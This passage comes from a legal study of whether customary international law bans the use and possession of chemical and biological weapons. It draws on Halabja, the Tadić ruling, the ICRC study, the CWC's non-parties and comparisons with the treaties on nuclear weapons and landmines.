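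The attacks led France to host a conference in Paris in January 1989, which 149 states, including Iraq, attended. Arab delegations wanted to link chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament but did not contest the ban on use. All participants affirmed their commitments not to use chemical weapons and condemned their use.

The final declaration can still be read more narrowly, because "commitments" could mean only those that each state already had. In a separate sentence, only the parties to the Protocol reaffirmed the prohibition "as established in it", which left their reservations in place, and the conference urged other states to join. A non-party could argue that states would not need to join if the ban already bound them. But states often write customary rules into treaties and urge others to join, and the non-parties at Paris condemned the use of gas without reserving any right to it.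 The declaration supports a universal ban on using gas first better than it supports a ban on using it in retaliation.

### Whether the ban applies in civil wars

NTI reads the Protocol as implicitly excluding civil wars because its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". On that reading, a government could gas rebels at home without breaking the Protocol, and only customary law could have prohibited such an attack before the CWC entered into force in 1997.

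In March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard gas and nerve agents, killing about 5,000 people, most of them civilians. Lorenzat classes the attack as part of a civil war because Iraq was attacking its own population, although pro-Iranian Kurdish fighters had just taken the town and the war with Iran was still going on. She is therefore cautious about resolution 612. The Security Council wrote only about the conflict between Iran and Iraq, and the record of the meeting where it adopted resolution 620 contains no debate that settles whether its members also had the Kurds in mind.

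Better evidence comes from the weeks after the ceasefire of 20 August 1988, when Iraqi forces attacked Kurdish villages in the north and refugees who reached Turkey described gas attacks. No enemy state was involved. On 7 September the twelve members of the European Community called on Iraq to respect humanitarian law, including the Geneva Protocol. Britain said that the attacks, if the reports were true, gravely violated both the Protocol and humanitarian law.

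The American government was more careful. On 9 September it acknowledged doubts about whether the Protocol's words "in war" covered internal conflicts, but said that gassing civilians would clearly violate the customary law governing such conflicts. This may be the best single piece of evidence for the rule, because the United States did not have to rely on the Protocol, expressly invoked custom, and was limiting a weapon it had in large quantities. However, its statement did not mention gas used only against rebel fighters.

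Iraq denied these attacks. According to an American official, its foreign minister also assured Washington in October that Iraq's renunciation of chemical weapons applied inside the country. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and several other governments supported Iraq's denial, and some accused the United States of a smear campaign. None of them argued that a government may gas its own citizens. Egypt's position is particularly useful evidence because Egypt never joined the CWC.

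Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on this exchange in October 1995. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities against civilians and prisoners, argued that the tribunal could not try him because the laws it applied covered only wars between states. Although he was not accused of using gas, the Appeals Chamber used chemical weapons as an example to show that rules about methods of warfare had spread to civil wars. After reviewing the statements of 1988, it concluded that "there undisputedly emerged a general consensus" against using the weapons in internal conflicts. It also reasoned that what is inhumane in a war between states "cannot but be inhumane and inadmissible in civil strife".

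Lorenzat does not think the Chamber's evidence, set out in five paragraphs, meets the ordinary test of practice and *opinio juris*. Nearly all the statements concerned one country in one year, and most came from Western governments. The appeal to inhumanity is morally persuasive, but it only explains why states ought to accept the rule and doesn't show that they had accepted it.

The Chamber held that only some of the rules for international wars also apply in civil wars, and only in their "general essence". In *Hadžihasanović* (2003), the tribunal's appeal judges repeated that no customary rule for international wars automatically applies in civil wars. This caution suits gas quite well, because some rules need adjusting and others don't. The ban on killing people with nerve agents can apply in a civil war unchanged, but the rule on tear gas needs adjusting because police may use tear gas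 against a crowd, and it is hard to say when a violent crowd has become an armed force.

The Chamber's conclusion is easier to defend now than it was in 1995. Nearly every state has since joined the CWC, whose ban on use covers civil wars. Colombia had a long civil war of its own, and its Constitutional Court held in 1995 that custom forbids chemical weapons in such wars. In December 2013 the General Assembly condemned chemical attacks in Syria's civil war as contrary to international law, by 127 votes to 13 with 47 abstentions. Lorenzat reports that the states that withheld support complained of a politicised and selective text and of interference in Syria's affairs.

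Practice before 1988 is harder to reconcile with a customary ban that covers civil wars. Lorenzat counts Halabja as the only documented use of chemical weapons in a civil war between 1900 and the war in Syria. That count is too low if it should include Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen in the 1960s, when Egypt was fighting for one side in a civil war there. Governments protested little against those attacks, so the customary ban probably came to cover civil wars decades after it was established for wars between states.

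The ban may not extend to police operations. In October 2002 armed Chechens took about 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces released a gas containing fentanyl-type drugs into the ventilation, killing about 125 hostages. Lorenzat treats the rescue as law enforcement rather than part of an armed conflict, though she notes that another scholar disagrees. If she is right, Rule 74 of the ICRC study did not apply, because the study covers only the law of armed conflict. Serbin's view that custom also forbids a state to poison people in peacetime needs support from outside that study.

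### The American letter and other criticism

In November 2006, John Bellinger and William Haynes, the chief lawyers of the US State and Defense departments, published the best-known criticism of the study. They argued that the study had not found enough state practice to support many of its rules. They pointed out that military manuals may reflect policy or operational convenience, and that a government may vote for a General Assembly resolution for reasons unrelated to customary law.

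Bellinger and Haynes used four rules to illustrate their objections. Rule 31 protects humanitarian relief workers, Rule 45 forbids severe damage to the environment, Rule 78 restricts exploding bullets, and Rule 157 allows national courts to try war crimes committed anywhere. They did not contest the rules on poison, germs or gas. But their letter called the four a "fair cross-section" and said that closer study of other rules might raise more concerns (quoted in Milanovic and Sivakumaran, 2022, *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study*), so the omission of Rule 74 is not an endorsement. The US Navy's handbook is better evidence that Washington accepts the core of the rule, at least for first use. Britain later made a similar complaint, telling a UN committee in 2008 that the study sometimes announced a rule too quickly.

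Two British scholars examined the weapons chapters in more detail. David Turns found several of the rules numbered 72 to 86 lacking in rigour. He suspected that the ICRC's wish for better compliance had led the authors to develop custom when they should have recorded it. Steven Haines doubted that custom could have grown so quickly out of recent treaties. His doubt is serious for blinding lasers, which states first banned by treaty in 1995, but it hardly applies to gas, because the Geneva Protocol was eighty years old when the study appeared.

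Both men also objected that the study tended to assume that a weapon forbidden between states is forbidden in civil wars too. This criticism does apply to gas. Anyone defending Rule 74 in civil wars has to cite the statements of 1988 and what followed them, and cannot rely on the study's label.

A more general complaint is that the study relied too much on what governments say and too little on what armies do. Henckaerts replied for the ICRC in 2007. He and other defenders of the study argue that words and conduct both count as practice, that a military manual carries weight because it instructs troops, and that the study weighed resolutions by their content and support. They also point out that a survey of battlefield conduct alone would count every atrocity as evidence against the rule it broke, even when all other states had condemned it.

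The ICRC has the stronger argument on gas. Lorenzat, who is critical of the study's method, accepts that opinions about legality must count for more than conduct in establishing a ban. As in *Lotus*, abstention alone is not conclusive, and in 1996 the ICJ was unwilling to infer a customary ban on nuclear weapons from fifty years without their use. But governments, including some that owned gas, have repeatedly said that the law forbids its use.

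Judges largely rely on the study without waiting for scholars to agree about it. Milanovic and Sivakumaran collected citations of it in government documents and in the judgments of national and international courts. They found that lawyers increasingly accept a rule as customary simply because it appears in the study. By July 2021 the study had 1,876 citations on Google Scholar, more than twice as many as a leading commentary on the 1977 Additional Protocols, and Milanovic and Sivakumaran expect its authority to grow. They add that early reviewers had a reason to criticise the study, because nobody wants to read an article that only praises a book.

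This makes it easier to win a case against a non-party, but it doesn't make the study more accurate. If courts cite the study and later editions cite the courts, a weak rule can look well supported. The danger is small for first use of gas, because a judge who ignored the study could reach the same result from the American statement of 1988, the Paris declaration and Iraq's excuses.

### Whether a victim may reply with gas

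Rule 74 contains no exception for a state that is itself under gas attack, but some of the best evidence for the rule supports a narrower ban. The US Navy's handbook called only first use illegal. In a note of 15 December 1988, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, lawyers at the Swiss foreign ministry advised that customary law forbids the first use of chemical weapons and permits a second use only as a reprisal in kind.

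According to the Swiss lawyers, a reprisal must be proportionate, be a last resort and match the attack, so a state whose enemy has sprayed herbicide may not respond with a gas that injures people. Like SIPRI, they thought these limits also applied to states with reservations to the Geneva Protocol. Their note is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because Switzerland had no chemical arsenal to protect.

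The ICRC study states its rule with more certainty than its commentary, which refers only to increasing evidence that retaliation in kind may now be unlawful. That evidence has grown since, as nearly every state has joined the CWC and so given up retaliating with chemical weapons, but most of it comes from treaty parties keeping their treaty promises.

The uncertainty matters in practice for very few states. Israel and North Korea are not parties to the CWC and have kept their reservations to the Protocol. If an enemy gassed Israeli troops, Israel could lawfully use gas against that enemy's forces under the Swiss view, within the limits on reprisals, but Rule 74 would prohibit it. No state has openly claimed a right to retaliate with gas in a war since the 1980s. Customary law now more likely bans all use than only first use, but the ban on first use is much more certain.

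### The accusations against Russia and Sudan

Ukraine concluded in a national report published in November 2026 that Russian forces are using riot-control agents on the battlefield. Britain endorsed this finding at the OPCW's annual conference, where its delegate said that the OPCW's Secretariat had confirmed that Ukraine's method met the Secretariat's own standards. As described, that confirmation covered the method, not the conclusion that Russia was responsible. OPCW teams had earlier found the tear gas CS in samples from the front line but had not attributed it to either side. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself.

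The CWC is enough to judge the case, but Russia's answer also matters for customary law, because the accusation concerns the conduct that Rule 75 covers, where custom is weakest. Russia could have used the old American argument that driving soldiers out of a trench with tear gas is lawful and more humane than shelling them. If it had, and no other state had objected, the customary rule on tear gas would have been weakened. Russia instead denied the act, which left the rule unchanged.

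Denials can protect a rule only if states' conduct remains generally consistent with it. If tear gas became routine in trench warfare, official denials would not preserve a general practice of abstaining from it.

The British delegate also accused Russia of poisonings away from the battlefield. He cited the use of the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020. He added that Navalny was "highly likely" killed in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in poisonous frogs. Russia denies these accusations too. The CWC covers such poisonings, but the ICRC's rules do not.

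Sudan's government has been fighting a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In May 2025 the United States announced that it had determined the government used chemical weapons in 2024, and said it would impose sanctions, but it did not publish its evidence with the announcement. Sudan rejected the accusation and set up a committee to investigate. Britain was more guarded in its statement of November 2026. It mentioned reports of "more systematic use", called the matter an allegation, and again asked Sudan to complete a credible inquiry and give the OPCW its full findings.

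If the accusation is true, Sudan has broken the CWC, which it joined in 1999. It matters for customary law that Sudan's government, at war with rebels on its own soil, has not claimed that this entitles it to use gas. Iraq did not claim this about the Kurds in 1988 either. Sudan's denial is weaker evidence of a customary ban than Iraq's, because Sudan has a treaty duty that applies in civil wars and Iraq then had none. If investigators confirm the attacks, other governments' silence about them could start to count as acceptance.

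## Whether customary law forbids possessing chemical or biological weapons

The accusations against Sudan concern possession as well as use. In September 2026 The New York Times and The Washington Post reported that Sudan's army developed chemical weapons over six months in 2024, tested bombs in the desert, built up a secret stockpile and then tried to conceal it, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). Sudan denies using chemical weapons, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

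If the newspapers are right, Sudan broke the CWC by making the weapons, whether or not it used them. But a party may withdraw from the CWC on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If Sudan withdrew and kept the weapons, other states could call this illegal only if customary law also forbids possession, or if the UN Security Council had ordered Sudan to disarm.

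### What lawyers have claimed

In *International Law and the Problem of Change*, Crawford (2018) saw "growing support" for a customary ban on retaliating with chemical weapons and, "almost as a corollary", for one on possessing them. He was then a judge of the ICJ but wrote in a personal capacity. He was describing a trend in opinion, and did not say that a ban on possession already existed. Most of the practice he cites also concerns use: centuries of treaties against poison, and governments' regular condemnation of gas attacks.

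Fortin (2016) makes a narrower claim. In *Prohibition prescrite au sous-paragraphe b de l’article premier de la Convention*, she argues that the CWC's ban on use, in sub-paragraph (b) of the first article, has become custom. She thinks this matters because the rule would then bind non-parties and states that withdraw from the treaty. She also rejects a strict separation between humanitarian and disarmament law for this rule. Her argument does not cover the ban on stockpiling, which is in sub-paragraph (a).

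Serbin cites many authorities for a customary ban on use, among them Lisa Tabassi, Stuart Casey-Maslen, and the commentary on the CWC by Walter Krutzsch, Eric Myjer and Ralf Trapp. He bases North Korea's duty to give up its stocks on a Security Council resolution instead. The British military lawyer William Boothby likewise describes the ban on using chemical weapons as custom that binds every state. He claims that the customary rule on biological weapons also covers possession.

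Most legal writing on the conduct of war, including the ICRC study, contains no rule against possession. This is only mild evidence that no such rule exists, because lawyers writing on that subject have little reason to discuss stockpiles.

### The case for a customary ban

Supporters can organise their argument around the conditions from the *North Sea* cases, the first of which is that a treaty provision must be capable of serving as a general rule. Fortin argues that the CWC's use ban meets this condition, and her reasoning also applies to stockpiling because both bans open with the words "never under any circumstances". The CWC also gives no state a privileged position, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the chairman of the negotiating committee presented the draft in 1992, he said that states could accept a total ban because its obligations were "absolutely non-discriminatory".

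Practice must then be extensive and virtually uniform, and it must include the states that the rule most affects. The General Assembly commended the CWC in 1992 without a vote, and 130 states signed it within two days of its opening. The states that declared stockpiles, including the United States and Russia, have destroyed them all, and few customary rules are supported by such expensive action from the states they most affect.

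Evidence of *opinio juris* is harder to find, but governments now talk about chemical weapons differently. The United States once kept nerve gas openly and defended doing so. Crawford wrote in 2018 that no state defended possession, even for deterrence. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have all officially denied producing or possessing chemical weapons. Staying out of the treaty for years doesn't usually signal disagreement with it, either. Crawford cites a 2003 OPCW paper that said the 45 remaining non-parties had not joined because they lacked money and staff and had more urgent problems, such as AIDS and desertification. Myanmar, which joined in 2015, blamed "domestic circumstances" for its delay.

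Supporters can also argue from use to possession, as Crawford's word "corollary" suggests. If custom forbids both starting a gas war and retaliating with gas, a state has no lawful use for a chemical arsenal in war. It could not lawfully threaten to use the arsenal as a deterrent either, because the ICJ reasoned in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that if humanitarian law forbids a particular use of a weapon, it also forbids threatening that use. Supporters conclude that the state has no right to possess the weapons.

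The last step of this argument does not follow. States can forbid everything one might do with a weapon without forbidding the weapon itself, as they did with gas between 1925 and 1997 for parties that had joined the Geneva Protocol without reservations. A stockpile may also deter an enemy without any explicit threat, or be traded away in negotiations. The premise about retaliation is uncertain too, because Israel and North Korea have kept their reservations to the Protocol.

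### The case against

The Baxter paradox weakens the case for a customary ban on possession more than the case for one on use. The destruction of the Russian and American stocks counts for little as evidence of custom, because the CWC required it. The ban on use is supported by statements from states not bound by any treaty and by the old rule against poison, but no comparable evidence exists for a ban on possession.

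Some state practice predates the CWC, so the treaty cannot explain it. In September 1991 Argentina, Brazil and Chile declared at Mendoza that they would not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical or biological weapons, and five Andean states renounced weapons of mass destruction at Cartagena that December. But the governments presented these declarations as voluntary commitments, and a government that renounces a weapon usually assumes that it was free to have it.

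The CWC's withdrawal clause also suggests that custom does not forbid possession. It preserves a withdrawing state's duties under other relevant rules of international law, "particularly" the Geneva Protocol, so the drafters chose a treaty that bans only use as their example. The clause refers to any relevant rules, however, and could also cover a customary ban on stockpiling. If such a ban existed, withdrawal would free a state from inspections and declarations but not from the main obligation.

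CWC members ask non-parties to accept the ban on possession but do not accuse them of breaking it, which suggests that customary law does not already forbid possession. When Syria, then outside the CWC, acknowledged in July 2012 that it had chemical weapons, foreign governments mostly warned it not to use them. Members' appeals to join the treaty are weaker evidence. In 2013 they urged the remaining states to join "as a matter of urgency and without preconditions", according to the OPCW's report on membership. Those who deny that a customary ban exists infer from such appeals that non-parties cannot already be bound. But states also urge one another to join treaties that restate custom, and the CWC adds inspections that custom lacks.

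Crawford's older proposal, to presume *opinio juris* when nearly every state has joined a treaty, would change the result. It would also bind the few states that have deliberately withheld their consent, unless they could show they had objected persistently. Refusing to sign a treaty is not a clear objection to a customary rule, and Egypt, which has not signed the CWC, has said it supports the treaty's principles. In a disarmament treaty, states accept limits in exchange for limits on their rivals, so the presumption would take away the bargaining position that a government stayed out to keep. The presumption is easier to justify for a rule that protects victims in war.

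On the present evidence, customary law probably does not forbid states to possess chemical weapons. The evidence that it permits possession has also weakened, because no state now openly claims the right to possess them that the United States and the Soviet Union once took for granted. But under the approach in *Lotus* and the ICJ's statement in *Nicaragua* on levels of armament, whoever says that a ban exists must prove it.

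### The four states outside the CWC

Custom on possession would matter most for the CWC's four non-parties, whose legal positions differ.

| | Geneva Protocol | BWC | What forbids chemical use | What forbids a chemical stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Joined 1969, with a reservation | Not joined | The Protocol and custom | Possibly its 1993 signature of the CWC |
| Egypt | Joined 1928, without a reservation | Signed 1972, not ratified | The Protocol and custom | No specific rule |
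| North Korea | Joined 1989, with a reservation | Joined 1987 | The Protocol, custom and Security Council orders | Security Council resolution 1718 |
| South Sudan | Not joined | Joined 2023 | Custom | No specific rule |

Israel denied producing or possessing chemical weapons in statements between 1987 and 1997 that the ICRC collected and Crawford cites. In 2012 it told the CWC's members that it "attaches great importance to the CWC and supports its goals". Its reservation to the Geneva Protocol is in tension with the denials, because it keeps a right to retaliate with weapons Israel says it does not have. Israel may also have a legal obligation from signing the CWC in 1993. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Building a new chemical arsenal would arguably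 breach that obligation, but it is less clear how long the obligation lasts after signature.

Egypt has no such duty under the CWC, which it never signed. It denied having chemical weapons in 1988 and 1990, and in April 2017 it supported a draft Security Council resolution condemning Syria's failure to cooperate with inspectors. But it refuses to join the CWC until Israel gives up nuclear weapons, which makes sense only if Egypt believes it still has a choice about whether to be bound. Egypt has stated this belief repeatedly and in public, and it is the best evidence from any non-party against a customary ban. Egypt signed the BWC in 1972, which may give it the same kind of interim duty over biological weapons that Israel has over chemical ones.

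North Korea denied having chemical weapons in 1989 and 1995, although South Korea's defence ministry believes the North has been producing them since the 1980s. Crawford also notes that United Nations experts reported in 2017 on suspected North Korean shipments of prohibited chemical weapons material to Syria. North Korean state media have complained about alleged American and South Korean stockpiles. These complaints add little to the case for a customary ban, though they suggest the government is unwilling to defend possession openly.

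South Sudan is the only one of the four whose duty not to use gas in war rests on custom alone. In a letter quoted by the OPCW (2023), South Sudan's government reported that the cabinet had approved accession to the CWC and that the matter was before the legislature. When the country first promised to join, in 2017, the head of the OPCW urged Egypt, Israel and North Korea to follow, according to the OPCW's *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention*. But taking steps to join a treaty against these weapons is not the same as saying that custom forbids possessing them.

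### Security Council orders

The Security Council can forbid a state to possess chemical or biological weapons without that state's consent to the order. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII allows the Council to order measures against threats to peace. Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. According to The Trench's *Taking stock of the chemical weapon ban*, the Italian lawyer Mirko Sossai pointed out at a 2014 meeting in Rome that the Council can therefore override disarmament treaties, but he worried that decisions about disarmament were increasingly moving to the Council.

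The Council used this power against Iraq in resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, agents, and research and manufacturing facilities, and to undertake never to acquire such weapons again. At the time, no treaty forbade Iraq to have chemical weapons, and it had signed the BWC but not ratified it.

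In the same resolution, the Council described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards "the objective of a global ban on chemical weapons". This wording shows that such a ban was not yet general law in 1991. As at Versailles in 1919, the victors imposed on a defeated state a limit that did not apply to themselves.

The order to North Korea came in resolution 1718 of 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. The Council decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and "all other existing weapons of mass destruction" completely, verifiably and irreversibly. The quoted phrase covers chemical and biological weapons, though that paragraph of the resolution does not name them. In resolution 2371 of August 2017, the Council also forbade North Korea to deploy or use chemical weapons and urged it to join the CWC. North Korea has rejected the Council's demands, but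 the Charter makes them binding.

In resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004, the Security Council, worried that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, ordered all states to pass and enforce laws that forbid *non-state actors* to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, and to control related materials. The CWC already required its parties to criminalise such conduct, and The Trench notes that the resolution extended a similar duty to UN members outside the treaty. Egypt, one such member, must therefore punish a private group that stores sarin in Cairo, but the resolution does not forbid the Egyptian army to store it.

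The Council defined a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This is poor evidence that a state can lawfully authorise someone to hold nerve gas, because the same definition had to cover nuclear weapons, which several states on the Council possessed and meant to keep.

None of these resolutions created a customary rule. States must obey the Council because the Charter, a treaty, requires it, and the Council can end what it has ordered. In December 2010 it lifted the weapons restrictions it had placed on Iraq under resolution 687. Iraq still could not lawfully make nerve gas, because it had joined the CWC the year before. But a vote by the Council's fifteen members could not have ended a customary ban. The Council also acts in response to threats to peace, which need not involve a breach of law. The United Nations commentary on custom accepts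 that resolutions can be evidence of what states believe the law is, but a resolution cannot create custom by itself.

The Council also treats states unequally, because each of its five permanent members can veto an order to itself or to a friendly government. The states most likely to receive an order are therefore those without a powerful protector. A customary ban would apply equally to all states, including Israel and North Korea.

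### Biological weapons

The case for a customary ban on possession is stronger for biological weapons than for chemical ones. The United States and France renounced biological weapons before any treaty required them to, whereas the chemical stocks were destroyed under a treaty obligation. No government seems to have openly claimed a right to a biological arsenal since the BWC entered into force in 1975, and even the Soviet Union denied having one. Open possession, which stood in the way of a customary ban on chemical weapons until the 1990s, therefore ended much earlier for biological weapons, and without inspections.

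Slow growth in the BWC's membership supports this argument slightly. In September 2015, according to The Trench, the BWC had 173 parties, while the CWC had just gained its 192nd. The states outside the BWC were not bound by its ban, and none is known to have claimed that it could lawfully stockpile anthrax. But most of them probably had no interest in stockpiling it, so their abstention is weak evidence under *Lotus*.

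Governments usually attribute the duty not to possess biological weapons to the BWC. In December 2017 the General Assembly welcomed the BWC parties' view that developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons are effectively prohibited "under Article I of the Convention". The Assembly could have described a duty binding every state, as it did in 1969 when it addressed use. Egypt's bargaining over whether to join the BWC also implies that it does not consider itself already bound. Boothby's claim that custom already prohibits possessing biological weapons is plausible, and much easier to defend than the same claim about nerve gas, but there is still little evidence of *opinio juris*.

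### What practice would settle the question

Statements by the CWC's members about the duties of non-parties would be stronger evidence of a customary ban than further compliance by members. If the members declared at a review conference that every state has a duty not to possess chemical weapons, whether or not it has joined, they would be describing general law and not only their own promises. Silence from non-parties such as Egypt and Israel could then count as acceptance, since the declaration would plainly call for a reply. An open objection would either show that the rule had not formed or begin a claim to be exempt from it.

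A state outside the CWC could also provide evidence of a customary ban. If North Korea destroyed its stocks and said that custom required this, its action would supply both state practice and *opinio juris* from a non-party. If it cited only resolution 1718, the destruction would show only that it was obeying the Security Council. If a non-party announced that it had a chemical arsenal, and other governments only expressed regret and invited it to join the CWC, the case for a customary ban would be much weaker.

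A state's withdrawal from the CWC would most directly test whether customary law forbids possession, because its treaty duty would end on a known date. Other governments would then have to decide whether to call its stockpile illegal or merely dangerous. No party has withdrawn. If South Sudan completes its accession, only three states will remain outside the treaty, and only their restraint could show what the law requires of non-parties.

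## How the three explanations fare on other weapons

No party has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, but five states left the anti-personnel mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. The three explanations all fit chemical weapons fairly well. They predict different things about mines and other weapons, which makes those weapons useful comparisons.

The consent view predicts that custom will not ban possession of any weapon, but it does not predict which uses custom will ban. The narrow form of the retaliation view predicts that custom will ban first use while states keep stocks to retaliate. The wider form predicts that custom will not take away anything powerful states rely on for their security. The observability view predicts that bans will form around conduct other states can see.

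### Nuclear weapons

Eight states openly say they have nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind states. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such in either treaties or custom.

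States that considered nuclear weapons illegal argued that the states possessing them had not used them for fifty years because they accepted a legal duty not to. Other states replied that the circumstances that might justify an attack had never arisen, and that they had always reserved a right to use the weapons if an armed attack threatened their vital security interests. The Court noted that states were "profoundly divided" over what non-use meant, so it could not find *opinio juris*. This applies the reasoning of *Lotus* to a harder case, because the nuclear powers had the weapons but said that the law was not why they chose not to use them.

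The General Assembly's resolutions did not establish a specific ban on using nuclear weapons. The Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal since 1961, but many states voted against several of the resolutions or abstained. The Court also noted that the 1961 resolution derived that illegality from general rules, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban had existed. It saw a "nascent *opinio juris*" against use, but concluded that many states' continued reliance on deterrence was hindering the development of a customary rule.

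The judges declined to rule on whether deterrence was lawful, but they gave great weight to the fact that states practised it, as the wider retaliation view predicts. The narrow version of that view fits badly, because most nuclear powers kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. In 1995 the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises promised not to use nuclear weapons against its non-nuclear members. All but China made an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power.

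Some states also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by accepting that five states possess nuclear weapons, accepted that those states might sometimes use them. They were reasoning from possession to use, whereas Crawford's "corollary" derives a ban on having gas from a ban on using it. Other states asked the International Court of Justice to treat possession itself as an unlawful threat. The Court replied that possession may indicate a readiness to use the weapons, but it did not treat possession alone as an unlawful threat.

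The opinion gave the consent view less support than its defenders might have hoped. Several states cited the sentence in *Nicaragua* about levels of armament to support a freedom to use nuclear weapons, and others objected that it concerned only possession. The judges did not settle the point, because the nuclear powers accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law limited what they could do.

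Applying that law did not produce an absolute ban either. The judges thought nuclear weapons were "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules protecting civilians and forbidding unnecessary suffering, and that using them would generally be unlawful. But they split seven to seven on the final formula, which passed on the president's casting vote and left open whether a state could use the weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. Greenwood calls the opinion inconclusive and unsatisfactory in several respects, but thinks it showed that nineteenth-century principles can still govern new weapons.

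States have continued to rely on nuclear deterrence. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans using and possessing nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said they would reject any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. In July 2026 Lithuania's parliamentary parties agreed on a plan to lift the country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026).

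### Mines and cluster munitions

The effects of anti-personnel mines are easy to see. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which has 162 parties, bans using, stockpiling, producing and transferring these mines.

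Customary law requires much less than the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*, find only that an army using landmines must take "particular care" to minimise their indiscriminate effects. Some lawyers argue that customary law goes further, but a proposal to make the use of anti-personnel mines a crime under the ICC's jurisdiction failed. The American Society of International Law lists the United States, China, India and Israel among the military powers outside the treaty. The United States championed a ban in the 1990s but never joined, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula.

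The five states that have now left all joined between 2003 and 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to strengthen deterrence and defence (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland, which also borders Russia, gave similar security grounds.

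The Ottawa Convention makes a withdrawing state wait six months, and longer if it is at war when that period ends. Human Rights Watch (2025) dates the withdrawal notices of the three Baltic states to 27 June 2025, Finland's to 10 July and Poland's to 20 August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, according to the demining charity MAG, which expected Poland's to follow on 20 February 2026. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 (UNN, *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*, 2026).

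These governments wanted to own mines as well as be free to lay them. President Alexander Stubb said that Finland would stockpile mines but not use them in peacetime, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*. Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from its own manufacturers.

Leaving the treaty would have brought little legal benefit if custom already banned mines. The four defence ministers also promised to remain committed to humanitarian law, so they evidently did not think it forbade the weapon. The states that stayed in the treaty did not clearly contradict them. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that these states, meeting in Geneva in December 2025, expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico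 and Panama, complained that this was too weak, but its concern was the damage to the treaty's aims. This is fairly good evidence against a customary ban on possession, but weaker evidence against a ban on use, because the departing states had not yet laid any mines for the others to condemn.

Ukraine, which is at war, instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since used and produced anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed, according to the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners for the ban. A government that tries to suspend a treaty accepts that the treaty would otherwise bind it, but it does not concede any duty under custom.

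Until recently the United States, which has not joined the treaty, had used anti-personnel mines only once since the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. Supporters of a customary ban can point to this restraint, but American presidents treated it as a policy they could change. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy allowing commanders to use mines without geographic limits. Russia, Iran and North Korea have also laid mines recently. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links rising casualties partly to new use and production.

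Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. A 2008 treaty bans using and possessing them, but the ICRC study has no specific rule on them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 124, which appears to include states that have signed but not ratified. It reports use by non-parties but no confirmed use by any party. Russia and Ukraine, both outside the treaty, have fired them at each other since 2022. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

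The withdrawals weaken a broader argument for custom. In 1996 the ICJ supported its view that most humanitarian treaty rules had become customary partly by observing that no state had ever used the withdrawal clauses in those treaties. That observation no longer holds for treaties banning weapons.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states agreed on a protocol that bans using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but does not ban making or keeping them. They did so before any army had used these lasers on a large scale. That same year the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that critics said could blind soldiers.

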